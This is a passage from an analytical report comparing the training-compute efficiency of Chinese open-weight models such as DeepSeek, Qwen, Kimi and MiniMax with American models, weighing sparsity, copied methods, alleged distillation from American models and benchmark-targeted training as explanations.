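Chinese open-weight models can also be compared with one another, which requires no guesses about American companies. Qwen3, released three months after R1, scored the same but took 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with the 3.5 × 10^24 that Epoch AI now lists for R1. With g at 3, Qwen3 should have needed only 2.6 × 10^24. It therefore used almost twice the compute predicted from R1, although it beat the trend measured from o1.

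V4-Pro's preview did no better than its compute predicted when compared with Kimi K2.5. K2.5, trained with 6.1 × 10^24 FLOP, scored 148.2 in January 2026. Three months later, V4-Pro scored one point more with 1.6 times the compute. At 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, a one-point gain should take only about 1.3 times as much, and three months of general progress should have reduced the compute needed.

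R1 and K2.5 were unusually efficient even among Chinese models, and the models that followed them did not always build on that gain. Someone who applied R1's unexplained factor to the next Chinese release, Qwen3, would have overestimated its capability.

### How the choice of tests moves V4's verdict

On the tests that DeepSeek chose, V4-Pro was only about two months behind. With that lag, the break-even figure falls to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP if g is 3 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP if g is 10, both well below GPT-4's compute. If the matched American model used 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, V4-Pro's factor would be between 4.6 and 5.7.

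| Tests | Lag | Factor, g = 3 | Factor, g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's | 8 months | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek's | 2 months | 5.7 | 4.6 |

V4-Pro is unremarkable on CAISI's tests if g is high, but on DeepSeek's tests it is nearly as impressive as R1 whatever the value of g. The table understates this difference because it uses the same American compute for both rows. DeepSeek's tests match V4-Pro to newer and stronger models, which probably took more compute than GPT-5.

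DeepSeek itself put Chinese models three to six months behind, rather than two, according to *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本* (2026), a Chinese translation published by Huxiu of an article by Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic of the newsletter Exponential View. With g at 3, a lag of three to six months puts the break-even figure between 1.3 and 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

The verdict on K3 depends on the tests in the same way. scaling01 measured a lag of about one and a half months on the Artificial Analysis index. With g at 3, that lag lowers K3's break-even figure from 2.8 × 10^25 to 2.2 × 10^25, about the same as GPT-4's compute.

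### MiniMax

MiniMax-M1 has no ECI, so it can't go in the main table. Its compute is also a little uncertain, because the published token counts work out to 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP, while Epoch AI lists 4.3 × 10^24.

M1 came out almost five months after R1 and used more compute. To be as efficient as R1 after allowing for general progress, it had to match a model that would have taken 6.6 to 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train in January 2025. That is about twice R1's compute and corresponds to an ECI of 142 or 143. DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 142.2 two weeks before M1's release, so the target was attainable, but no common score shows whether M1 reached it.

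M2.7, released in March 2026, scored 146.0 with 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, eleven months after o3. With g at 3, M2.7 would be on trend if o3 had used 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of GPT-4's compute. If o3 used 4 × 10^25 FLOP, M2.7's factor is 8.6, higher than any in the main table.

That result is fragile. With an eleven-month lag, the factor depends heavily on g, and raising g to 10 cuts the factor to 2.8. The 90 per cent interval for M2.7's score extends down to 138.5, which would put M2.7 below R1. The compute figure also leaves out post-training.

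### New training runs and updates to old ones

Qwen3, K2, V4-Pro and K3 each came from a new pre-training run, so each is a separate test of whether compute predicts capability. R1, R1-0528, V3.1 and V3.2 all build on V3's parameters, so counting them as four surprises would count the efficiency of one pre-training run four times. Similarly, K2 Thinking and K2.5 build on K2, and M2.7 builds on M2.

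Even the new runs are not fully independent. K2 follows V3's design, and V4 uses the optimizer that Moonshot scaled up for K2. V4-Pro and V4-Flash are separate runs, but DeepSeek trained them at about the same time with similar methods, so they shouldn't count as two independent confirmations.

Epoch AI's scores for models built on DeepSeek-V3 rose from 133.1 in December 2024 to 146.5 for V3.2 a year later, while its estimate of their total compute rose by only 27 per cent. The leading models as a group gain 14 points a year, so DeepSeek kept pace with them for most of a year without a new base model. Almost none of DeepSeek's improvement would show up in an estimate based on compute.

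Scores rose unevenly, and V3.1 shows how noisy a single score can be. It scored 138.9 in August 2025, below R1, which was released seven months earlier and used slightly less compute. By that score, V3.1 did much worse than its compute predicted. V3.2-Exp followed less than six weeks later and scored 145.2, although DeepSeek had found it about equal to V3.1-Terminus, the September revision of V3.1. A real gain of six points in that time is unlikely. The interval for V3.1 runs from 136.1 to 150.7, so its score was probably too low, and V3.2 is the better model for the comparison.

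The most striking result comes from an update, V4-Flash-0731, which scored 154.4 with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, less than V3 had used. The first American model to score at least as high was Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026. V4-Flash-0731 would be on trend only if Opus 4.6 had been trained with between 4.2 and 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a fifth to a third of GPT-4's compute, which is very hard to believe.

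DeepSeek didn't disclose how much compute the additional post-training took. But even if it took as much as pre-training, the break-even range would double and still be below GPT-4's compute. The preview of the much larger V4-Pro had looked fairly ordinary in April. An analyst who judged the V4 generation by that preview would have been wrong about what DeepSeek could do by the end of July with a quarter of the compute.

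### Did other open-weight models do as well?

If Chinese developers have a special advantage, their models should outscore American models released around the same time and trained with similar compute. The table compares such models, limited to those with open weights, using Epoch AI's figures from before the September scores. It lists reasoning models separately because long answers raise scores without adding much to training compute.

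| Model | Developer | Release | Compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without long reasoning** | | | | |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | December 2024 | 0.9 × 10^24 | 131.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google DeepMind | March 2025 | 2.3 × 10^24 | 131.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | DeepSeek | March 2025 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 137.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | April 2025 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 133.1 |
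| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | April 2025 | 4.1 × 10^24 | 130.6 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 140.6 |
| **With long reasoning** | | | | |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | DeepSeek | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek | August 2025 | 3.6 × 10^24 | 138.9 |
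| GLM-4.6 | Z.ai | September 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 141.4 |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored in the same range as the Chinese reasoning models, about a point below R1-0528 and GLM-4.6 and two points above V3.1. Alibaba's July update to Qwen3 scored five points higher than gpt-oss-120b with the same compute. That gap is large, but the uncertainty intervals of the two scores overlap.

Measured against o1, as Qwen3 and K2 were, gpt-oss has an unexplained factor of 4.1 with g at 3 and 1.9 with g at 10. OpenAI made gpt-oss, so the skill of Chinese labs is not a plausible explanation. Either the guess for o1's training compute is too high, or smaller open-weight models of 2025 generally got more from their compute than the closed flagships. Both explanations would also apply to the Chinese models. With g at 3, Qwen3's factor of 5.6 is only 1.4 times that of gpt-oss, and K2's 7.2 is 1.8 times.

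K2 is the best evidence for a Chinese advantage. It nearly matched gpt-oss without long reasoning, was released almost a month earlier, and used about 40 per cent less compute. It also scored far higher than any open-weight model Meta or Google released that spring.

The older models don't show such a clear advantage. Llama 4 Maverick, released three months after V3, matched V3's score with a third less compute, which is almost exactly what general progress predicts. Allowing for that progress, Maverick was about as efficient as V3, the base model for R1, although by then DeepSeek's update to V3 scored four points higher. Llama 4 Scout, which Meta released the same day as Maverick, used nearly twice as much compute and scored lower.

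Phi-4 suggests that V3's efficiency was not unique. Microsoft released Phi-4 in the same month, and it scored only two points lower with less than a third of the compute. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 9 points, Phi-4 used its compute about twice as efficiently as V3. However, Phi-4 is a small model, and small models can score well on exam-style tests while storing far fewer facts than larger ones.

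Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, doesn't seem to have an ECI. But Epoch AI reports that it outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. By the parameter rule, that means a sixth of the compute at equal size. Better pre-training doesn't explain the whole reduction, because Olmo 3's training included some distillation. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 series would be another useful comparison, but it also seems to lack an ECI.

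American developers' models differ from one another in efficiency far more than gpt-oss differs from the Chinese models. xAI announced Grok 3 a week before Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI lists Grok 3's training compute as 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than ten times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Grok 3 scored almost three points lower. Measured against Grok 3, Qwen3's unexplained factor would be about 59, mostly because Grok 3 performed poorly for its compute. Epoch AI considers both Grok 3 and Grok 4 probably inefficient for their size. The result of comparing a Chinese model with an American one therefore depends heavily on which American model is used.

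### The Exponential View estimate

Azhar and Petrovic visited 14 Chinese AI and robotics developers and then estimated, in May 2026, that Chinese developers get four to seven times as much intelligence from each unit of compute as scaling laws predict.

According to Huxiu's translation, Azhar and Petrovic started from each country's total stock of AI chips. The United States had about three times as much deployed AI compute as China in 2023 and nearly eight times as much by early 2026. The authors assumed that about half of China's compute serves customers and isn't available for training. On that assumption, Chinese developers had roughly as much training compute at the end of 2025 as American developers had in mid-2023. If capability depended on compute alone, Chinese models should have been at least two years behind. CAISI put the gap at eight months, and Azhar and Petrovic attributed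 the difference to efficiency.

But their framework holds training efficiency roughly constant over time, so the estimate includes progress that every developer shares. If we read four to seven as a compute ratio at equal capability, we can put it directly into the formula. Eight months of general progress at g = 3 account for a factor of 2.1, which leaves a factor of 1.9 to 3.4 unexplained. At g = 10, the remaining factor is 0.9 to 1.5, which leaves roughly nothing unexplained.

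A country's chip stock is also a poor guide to the compute used in any one training run. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax uses more than twice as large a share of its research compute for final runs as OpenAI does. With equal research compute, its final runs could therefore be more than twice as large, and an analyst looking only at chip stocks would mistake the effect of that extra training compute for efficiency. In the other direction, Azhar and Petrovic point out that China's compute is divided among many more developers, so each has less for its own models than one would expect from the national total.

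The assumption that half of compute was set aside for customers is also rough. If the true share were a quarter, Chinese developers would have had 1.5 times as much compute for training, and the estimate would fall to between 2.7 and 4.7 before any allowance for general progress. The authors estimate Chinese usage at about 9,000 trillion tokens a month in February 2026, but the translators note that the official figure for March was 140 trillion a day, less than half that rate.

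At the other extreme, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that neither DeepSeek's models nor Kimi K2 is strong evidence of a Chinese advantage in compute efficiency, because most advances spread quickly between the US and China. The comparison with gpt-oss supports this for most Chinese models of 2025, with K2 as the main exception. V4-Flash-0731 may be another exception, but the table has no American open-weight model recent enough to compare with it.

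### Is K3 just a big model?

K3 is the release where size is the most obvious explanation for performance. The blogger thezvi argued in *On Kimi K3* that, allowing for some overperformance on benchmarks, the model isn't clearly different from what one would expect of a 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi model. He also noted that its preliminary ECI was exactly on the trend line for Chinese models.

Two of his figures have since changed. He inferred from the number of experts that K3 had about 50 billion active parameters, but it has 104 billion. K3 therefore took about twice as much compute per token as he assumed, which strengthens his case. On the other hand, K3's preliminary score was about 155.5, and Epoch AI later gave it 157.3. The difference is about a month and a half of progress at the leaders' pace.

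thezvi also reports an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who judged K3's pre-training by how well it does mathematics without writing out its reasoning. Greenblatt put it about halfway between Anthropic's Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 and concluded that K3 was about eight months behind. thezvi himself thinks its post-training is closer to the leaders. An eight-month lag raises K3's break-even figure to 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP with g at 3. A leading American model of late 2025 could easily have used about that much, so K3's pre-training looks close to the trend.

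Comparing K3 with K2.5 checks the prediction without using an American model. K3 scored 9.1 points more than K2.5 less than six months later. If Moonshot trained K3 on 30 trillion tokens, it used about three times as much compute as K2.5, which predicts a gain of 4.4 points at 9 points per tenfold increase in compute. General progress at g = 3 adds 2.0 points, for a total of 6.4. The remaining 2.7 points are equivalent to doubling the compute. If Moonshot instead used 50 trillion tokens, the predicted gain rises to 8.4 points, which is nearly all of the improvement.

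## Where could the extra efficiency have come from?

If g is 3, Qwen3, V4-Pro and Kimi K2 used roughly 2.5 to 4 times less compute than the field's trend predicts. The savings could have come from better design, methods copied from other developers, distillation from American models, or training aimed at popular benchmarks. All four probably contributed, but they differ in how much they can explain and in whether they could take a developer past the leaders.

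### Sparsity as a substitute for compute

Predicting any one token draws on only a small part of what a model has learned, so a mixture-of-experts model can hold more knowledge than a dense one for the same compute per token. The effect could be large. If activating about one parameter in 30 is equivalent to using roughly six times the raw compute, V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP was equivalent to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in a dense model.

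The evidence comes from experiments at Apple, where Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025, *Parameters vs FLOPs*) trained models on budgets between 3 × 10^19 and 10^21 FLOP, with between 0 and 98 per cent of the experts inactive for each token. At every budget, sparser models reached a lower loss, provided there was no limit on their total size. Judging by their curves, a dense model would need about three times as much compute to match the loss of a model with one expert in eight active, and six to seven times as much to match one with one in 32 active.

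V3 activates one in 32 of its experts for each token, but about one in 18 of its parameters, because every token also passes through the attention layers and a shared expert. K2, V4-Pro and K3 activate between one in 27 and one in 33 of their parameters.

Sparse models save compute but not training data. For a given compute budget, the best sparse model has fewer active parameters than the best dense one and trains on more text. At 10^21 FLOP, the best number of active parameters was about 2.9 billion for a dense model and 1.3 billion for a sparse model with one expert in 20 active. A sparse model that matches a dense one with a sixth of the compute needs about the same number of tokens, so the whole saving comes from having fewer active parameters.

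Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens. By this argument, a sparse model could match it with the same number of tokens, about 68 billion active parameters and 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. V3 needed only 37 billion active parameters. Sparsity would reduce the compute gap between Llama 3.1 405B and V3 from 11.5-fold to 1.9-fold, and five months of general progress at g = 3 would account for most of the rest. Sparsity and general progress overlap somewhat, because general progress includes the spread of sparse models.

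### How well the sixfold figure holds up

Researchers at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, tested the idea directly. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, defined

efficiency leverage = C_dense ÷ C_sparse

where the two models reach the same loss. They trained over 300 models, fitted a formula to the results and predicted a leverage of more than seven at 10^22 FLOP with about 3 per cent of the experts active. They then trained a sparse model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense one with 6.1 billion on the same trillion tokens. The final losses were within 0.01 of each other. The sparse model averaged 45.5 on their tests and the dense one 44.0, although the sparse model had used only a seventh of the compute.

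Leverage also grew with the compute budget. Extending the formula to V3's design and compute gives a factor of about 12, but this is weak evidence because V3 took over 600 times as much compute as the sparse test model.

Other evidence suggests a smaller effect. In Moonshot's trials for K2, activating one expert in 32 instead of one in 8 cut training compute by a factor of about 1.5, while Apple's curves imply a factor of 2 for the same change. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) credit mixture-of-experts designs with a factor of only 2, but they took that value from earlier literature and didn't test it.

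Some of that literature probably understates the gain. Tian and colleagues point out that an influential early study trained all its models on one fixed dataset, which leaves sparse models undertrained. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) found that very small sparse models, with 10 million active parameters, did worse than dense ones when trained on 200 million tokens, an amount that suits a dense model, but did better with more training. A gain of four to seven times over a dense model seems reasonable for V3's sparsity.

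Further increases in sparsity bring smaller gains. *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) argues that when only a few experts are active, giving them more compute soon stops helping. Moonshot gained only about 15 per cent in efficiency by activating one expert in 48 instead of one in 32.

Lower loss doesn't always mean greater ability. Tian and colleagues' sparse model had a higher average score than the model they compared it with, but it scored 35.7 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, while the other model scored 48.0. Abnar and colleagues found that, at equal loss, sparser models did worse on reading comprehension.

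Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, trained models with between 8 and 256 experts per layer on 125 billion tokens. As they added experts, recall of facts kept improving, but performance on school mathematics problems peaked and then sometimes fell, even while the loss kept falling. Neither reinforcement learning nor more computation when answering changed this. Reasoning was best at around 20 training tokens per total parameter.

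DeepSeek was close to that ratio, with 22 tokens per parameter for V3 and 21 for V4-Pro. Moonshot used 15 for K2 and, if it trained K3 on 30 trillion tokens, only 11 for K3. K3 may therefore have had too little data for its size, which would fit its weakness in hard mathematics. But the ratio is at best a loose guide, because the models in the study were far smaller than these and Qwen3 is good at mathematics with about 150 tokens per parameter.

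American developers use sparse models too, which is a bigger problem for this explanation. Nakamura and colleagues list Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a sparse model, and *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) cites models from Moonshot and OpenAI as examples of a trend towards greater sparsity. If a closed American model activates one in eight of its experts, V3's greater sparsity would make it only 1.5 to 2 times as efficient as that model. Sparsity can explain most of V3's advantage over Llama 3.1 405B, but probably only part of K2's advantage over o1.

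Some of the rest could come from other design changes, such as the Muon optimizer, which Moonshot says halves the compute needed. But savings measured separately can't simply be multiplied together. Gundlach and colleagues tested several older improvements one at a time and found gains that multiplied to 21.7x. Combining the improvements gave a gain of only 7.9x. Multiplying a sixfold gain from sparsity by a twofold gain from Muon would therefore probably overstate K2's efficiency.

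More efficient attention is a popular explanation in the press. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, quotes Brendan Burke, an analyst at Futurum Group, as saying that Chinese developers cut the complexity of attention calculations by an order of magnitude. This helps explain why their models need little compute to run on long texts, but it explains much less about training compute, because most pre-training uses short texts.

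### Borrowed methods

Chinese developers didn't have to invent most of the methods they use. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the models they were based on. DeepSeek had developed only 5 of the 17 he listed for V3. He thinks even this figure overstates the Chinese share, because developers tend to cite their own work.

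Methods spread through papers, through researchers who talk to each other or change jobs, and through attempts to work out what a rival did. Just knowing that something is possible can help a lot. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which a small team of academics nearly reproduced within seven months despite limited public information.

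Reasoning models are the most important case here. OpenAI showed that long reasoning worked, and several other developers had their own reasoning models within months. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that long reasoning was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. But this gain doesn't explain why R1 needed less compute than o1, which also used long reasoning.

The calculation already allows for the field's progress, which limits how much of the unexplained factor copying in general can explain. The factor rises if a developer adopts new methods unusually fast, or if the American model was built on an older base than its release date suggests. o1 may have had an older base. If OpenAI built it on GPT-4o, released in May 2024, then DeepSeek had about seven months of new methods to draw on for V3, rather than the four months between o1 and R1. With g at 3,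 that lowers R1's factor from 6.9 to about 5.

The leaders can copy too, since DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their designs in detail. American companies also work on sparse models. *Think Smart About Sparse Compute*, by Elango, Bhatia and colleagues, presents an Nvidia design that addresses data movement, which is often the main bottleneck when people use such a model. Copying also takes time. A developer that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need to train a model with it, which Epoch AI assumes takes about three months. Copying has not removed the need for experiments either, and MiniMax and Z.ai still spend most of their research compute on them.

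It is less clear whether developers with little compute can invent new methods as quickly as the leaders. Their lack of compute may lead them to try risky ideas for saving it, and they lose less when an experiment fails than a company with much larger training runs would. But Epoch AI expects the leaders to innovate faster, because they can run more experiments and pay researchers more. It estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for purchasing power.

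Barnett's catalogue is more encouraging for small developers. About half of the innovations in it could have been developed with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or with eight H100 chips. His figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the real requirements were higher.

A simple count also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as a breakthrough. Gundlach and colleagues found that two changes account for 88 per cent, on a logarithmic scale, of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct up to 2023. These were the move from older networks to the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, and a better balance between parameters and data. Both save more as the compute budget grows, so developers with the largest budgets benefit most.

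Inventing the Transformer took little compute. Barnett estimates that the experiments in the original paper used 4 × 10^19 FLOP, about 1/80,000 of the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3. A Chinese developer could plausibly make a discovery that important, but it would have more trouble keeping the benefit to itself, because a rival with ten times the compute could gain more from the same idea.

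### The distillation accusations

A developer that wants to learn from a rival's closed model usually gets only the model's text, not the token probabilities that Alibaba could use when it distilled its own models. The developer can fine-tune its model on the rival model's answers to many questions, or use the rival model to grade its model's answers during reinforcement learning.

Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026). It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Epoch AI's estimate that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens implies about 7,700 tokens per MiniMax exchange. The last column assumes the same length for the other two companies.

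| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets | Estimated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies | 1.2 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, operating a computer, vision | 26 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Coding, tool use | 100 billion |

DeepSeek accounts for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges. That makes it harder to attribute DeepSeek's efficiency to Claude, though a few well-chosen grading tasks could be more useful than their length suggests. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

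Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms. In Moonshot's case, it matched the data to the public profiles of senior staff. It also argues that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models. The evidence for that broader claim is weaker, because request logs show what a company collected but not how much its models improved as a result. Anthropic competes with these companies and uses the accusation to argue for export controls.

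It isn't the only accuser. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people with alleged links to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface as early as 2024, and Google reported similar attempts against Gemini. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in April 2026 that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. TechRadar reported that the State Department also told its diplomats to raise the issue with other governments.

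On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory, AA26-251A. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The advisory lists which models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests, as The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reported that the agencies consider distillation central to the companies' strategy.

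According to Osmonbekov, the agencies also claimed that distillation had let DeepSeek understate its training cost at $5.6 million. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and attributed the country's progress to its own scientific work.

The claim about cost is only partly convincing. V3's parameter count and chip-hours both support the cost DeepSeek gave for the final training run, and distillation doesn't change that calculation. DeepSeek's figure could leave out payments for American models' outputs, but even at o1's price of $60 per million tokens, four billion tokens would have cost $240,000, or about 4 per cent of the total. A much larger omission would be the money American companies spent developing those models, which DeepSeek didn't have to pay.

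### How much distillation could save

DeepSeek provided some of the best evidence when it used R1's answers to train smaller models, including several from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The table gives the scores Epoch AI reports for R1 and three of the smaller models.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
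| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model scores almost as high as R1 on MATH but more than 22 points lower on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI calculates that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and a hundredfold or more on MATH. Such different results suggest that distillation transfers some skills much better than others, so neither figure is a good measure of how much compute it saves for general ability.

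Broader comparisons give smaller figures. Epoch AI treats Olmo 3's sixfold reduction in training tokens as an upper limit on distillation's contribution, because other improvements also played a part. OpenAI's "mini" models provide another rough guide. Epoch AI believes they are distilled and probably several times smaller than the originals. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time, although the mini models do noticeably worse on some tests, especially those that require a lot of factual knowledge.

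From this evidence, Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed by a factor of several, but not by a factor of ten. That would be enough to account for the unexplained factors of Qwen3, V4-Pro and perhaps K2. Distillation also needs little data. About four billion tokens are enough to distill R1, and training a 32-billion-parameter model on them takes 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, which is negligible next to pre-training.

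Distillation from American models probably doesn't explain most of the gap. V3's base model outperformed Llama 3.1 405B's, and a few billion tokens of distilled text would have been a tiny part of its 14.8 trillion training tokens. R1-Zero, the trial version of R1, learned to reason without any worked examples to imitate. Models that carry out long tasks also still need large-scale reinforcement learning, because they have to learn from their own mistakes. Distillation is a more likely explanation for some of the later gains in coding and tool use, where Anthropic says Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated their requests.

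It could also help explain why gpt-oss-120b did about as well for its compute as many Chinese models. OpenAI had stronger models of its own that gpt-oss-120b could learn from.

### Should the teacher's compute count?

Whether to count the compute used to train the teacher model depends on the question. If the question is how much compute a developer needs to build a model today, the teacher's training doesn't count, because the teacher already exists. The teacher then adds only the compute used to generate its answers, which is small.

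Judging whether the developer could have reached the same level alone requires counting at least some of the compute used to train the teacher model. The evidence that R1 learned its abilities from o1 is poor, but if it did, adding all of o1's estimated compute would raise R1's total from about 4 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP and eliminate its tenfold advantage. The same rule would have to apply to American models that learned from earlier American models, and to every model that learned from the same teacher, so the same training run would be counted in many totals.

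Leaving the teacher's training compute out of an efficiency estimate is more sensible, as long as the estimate states that the result depends on access to a teacher. Comparing two models that both had strong teachers, such as gpt-oss-120b and a distilled Chinese model, partly avoids this dependence.

### Training aimed at benchmarks

A developer can raise a model's benchmark score by training it on thousands of tasks similar to the benchmark's questions, without copying the questions themselves. Reinforcement learning needs many tasks with answers that software can check, and popular benchmarks contain tasks of this kind. Training on similar tasks makes the model better at that type of problem, so its score improves more than its ability elsewhere. Distillation can have the same effect when the developer chooses the training questions with particular tests in mind.

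American developers also use targeted training, so only the difference between the two sides affects the comparison. Even a small difference matters, because at about 9 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each tenfold increase in compute, two extra points make a model look as if it had used 1.7 times as much compute. To explain Qwen3's whole factor of 2.5, targeted training would need to have raised its score by 3.6 points more than it raised o1's. For K2, the difference would need to be 5.5 points. A 3.6-point difference is plausible, given how uncertain the scores are, but 5.5 points would require a lot of targeting in a model that scored well on many different tests.

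V4-Pro gives a rough idea of how much the choice of tests matters. With g at 3, its unexplained factor was 1.7 times as high on the tests DeepSeek chose as on those the US government's testers used. Some of that difference may reflect real strengths in mathematics and science that DeepSeek's tests happened to favour.

Everyday use gives some evidence that the abilities are real. Larridin, a company that measures how businesses use AI, told Osmonbekov that GLM-5.2 and recent Kimi models handle about 75 per cent of the engineering tasks it tracks "reasonably well", at a fifth of the cost of American models. The American models were still better at the most complex tasks. One would expect this if benchmark scores somewhat exaggerated the Chinese models' abilities.

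### Catching up and getting ahead

Of the four explanations, only new designs and training methods could by themselves take a developer past the leaders. Benchmark training can put a model at the top of a ranking without making it the most capable. Distillation gives a model real abilities, but mostly ones the leader's models already have, and the leader can limit access to its best models. A developer can likewise copy a method only after someone else has used it.

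Even then, the advantage would have to be large and lasting to matter. Epoch AI describes the typical Chinese developer as having about a tenth of the leaders' compute. Sparsity's factor of four to seven wouldn't make up for that even if every American model were dense. A developer that publishes its weights and methods also lets its rivals use them in their next training run. Alibaba keeps several of its models closed, which could protect such an advantage for longer, though methods would still spread as researchers talked and changed jobs.

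Methods that only help a developer catch up can still make it easier to overtake the leaders later, because a developer that is close behind needs a smaller breakthrough. At the leaders' pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a seven-month lag is equivalent to about eight times the compute, and K3's five-month lag to between four and five times. A discovery as valuable as sparsity could close a gap of that size if the American developers didn't have it too.

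## Did analysts and regulators change their assumptions after January 2025?

Analysts raised their estimates of the yearly efficiency gain, but mostly for reasons unrelated to Chinese models. The standard estimate in 2024 was about 3-fold. By February 2026, one of the researchers behind it preferred 10-fold and thought the true value could easily be anywhere from 2-fold to 50-fold. Legislators changed their assumptions less. The European Union kept its training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and California adopted one of 10^26 FLOP eight months after R1's release.

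### Where the value of 3 came from

The estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text. The results show how well each model predicts the next token. Ho and colleagues began with an existing scaling law:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the prediction error, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, and the other letters are constants. To represent better methods, the researchers replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow with the date, t:

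N_eff = N × e^(a × t) and D_eff = D × e^(b × t)

A 2023 model then counts as a larger 2012 model trained on more text. The best-fitting growth rates, a and b, show how fast methods improved. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the two rates add. Together, they doubled effective compute every 8.4 months, which multiplied it by 2^(12 ÷ 8.4), or about 2.7, each year. Most people round this to 3.

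The 95 per cent interval for the doubling time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, equivalent to a gain of between 6.3-fold and 1.8-fold a year. This understates the uncertainty because it assumes the equation has the right form. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 variants, and the ten that predicted best gave an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months, where 1.5 months would mean a 256-fold gain a year.

The estimate was also a poor fit for R1. Ho and colleagues warned that their method can't measure progress over short periods, and R1 followed o1 by four months. They excluded post-training, which turned V3 into R1. They also assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Anson Ho later called this assumption "clearly false" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and cited an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that, because of it, the true rate could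 be as much as nine times slower. The unexplained factor measures differences between developers, so a rate that assumes there are none can only be a rough baseline for it.

### The first responses to R1

Within days of the fall in Nvidia's shares, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, in which he guessed that the cost of a given capability was falling about fourfold a year. In 2020, his team had estimated the yearly gain at 1.68-fold. He thought progress had sped up since then, but he didn't attribute this to DeepSeek.

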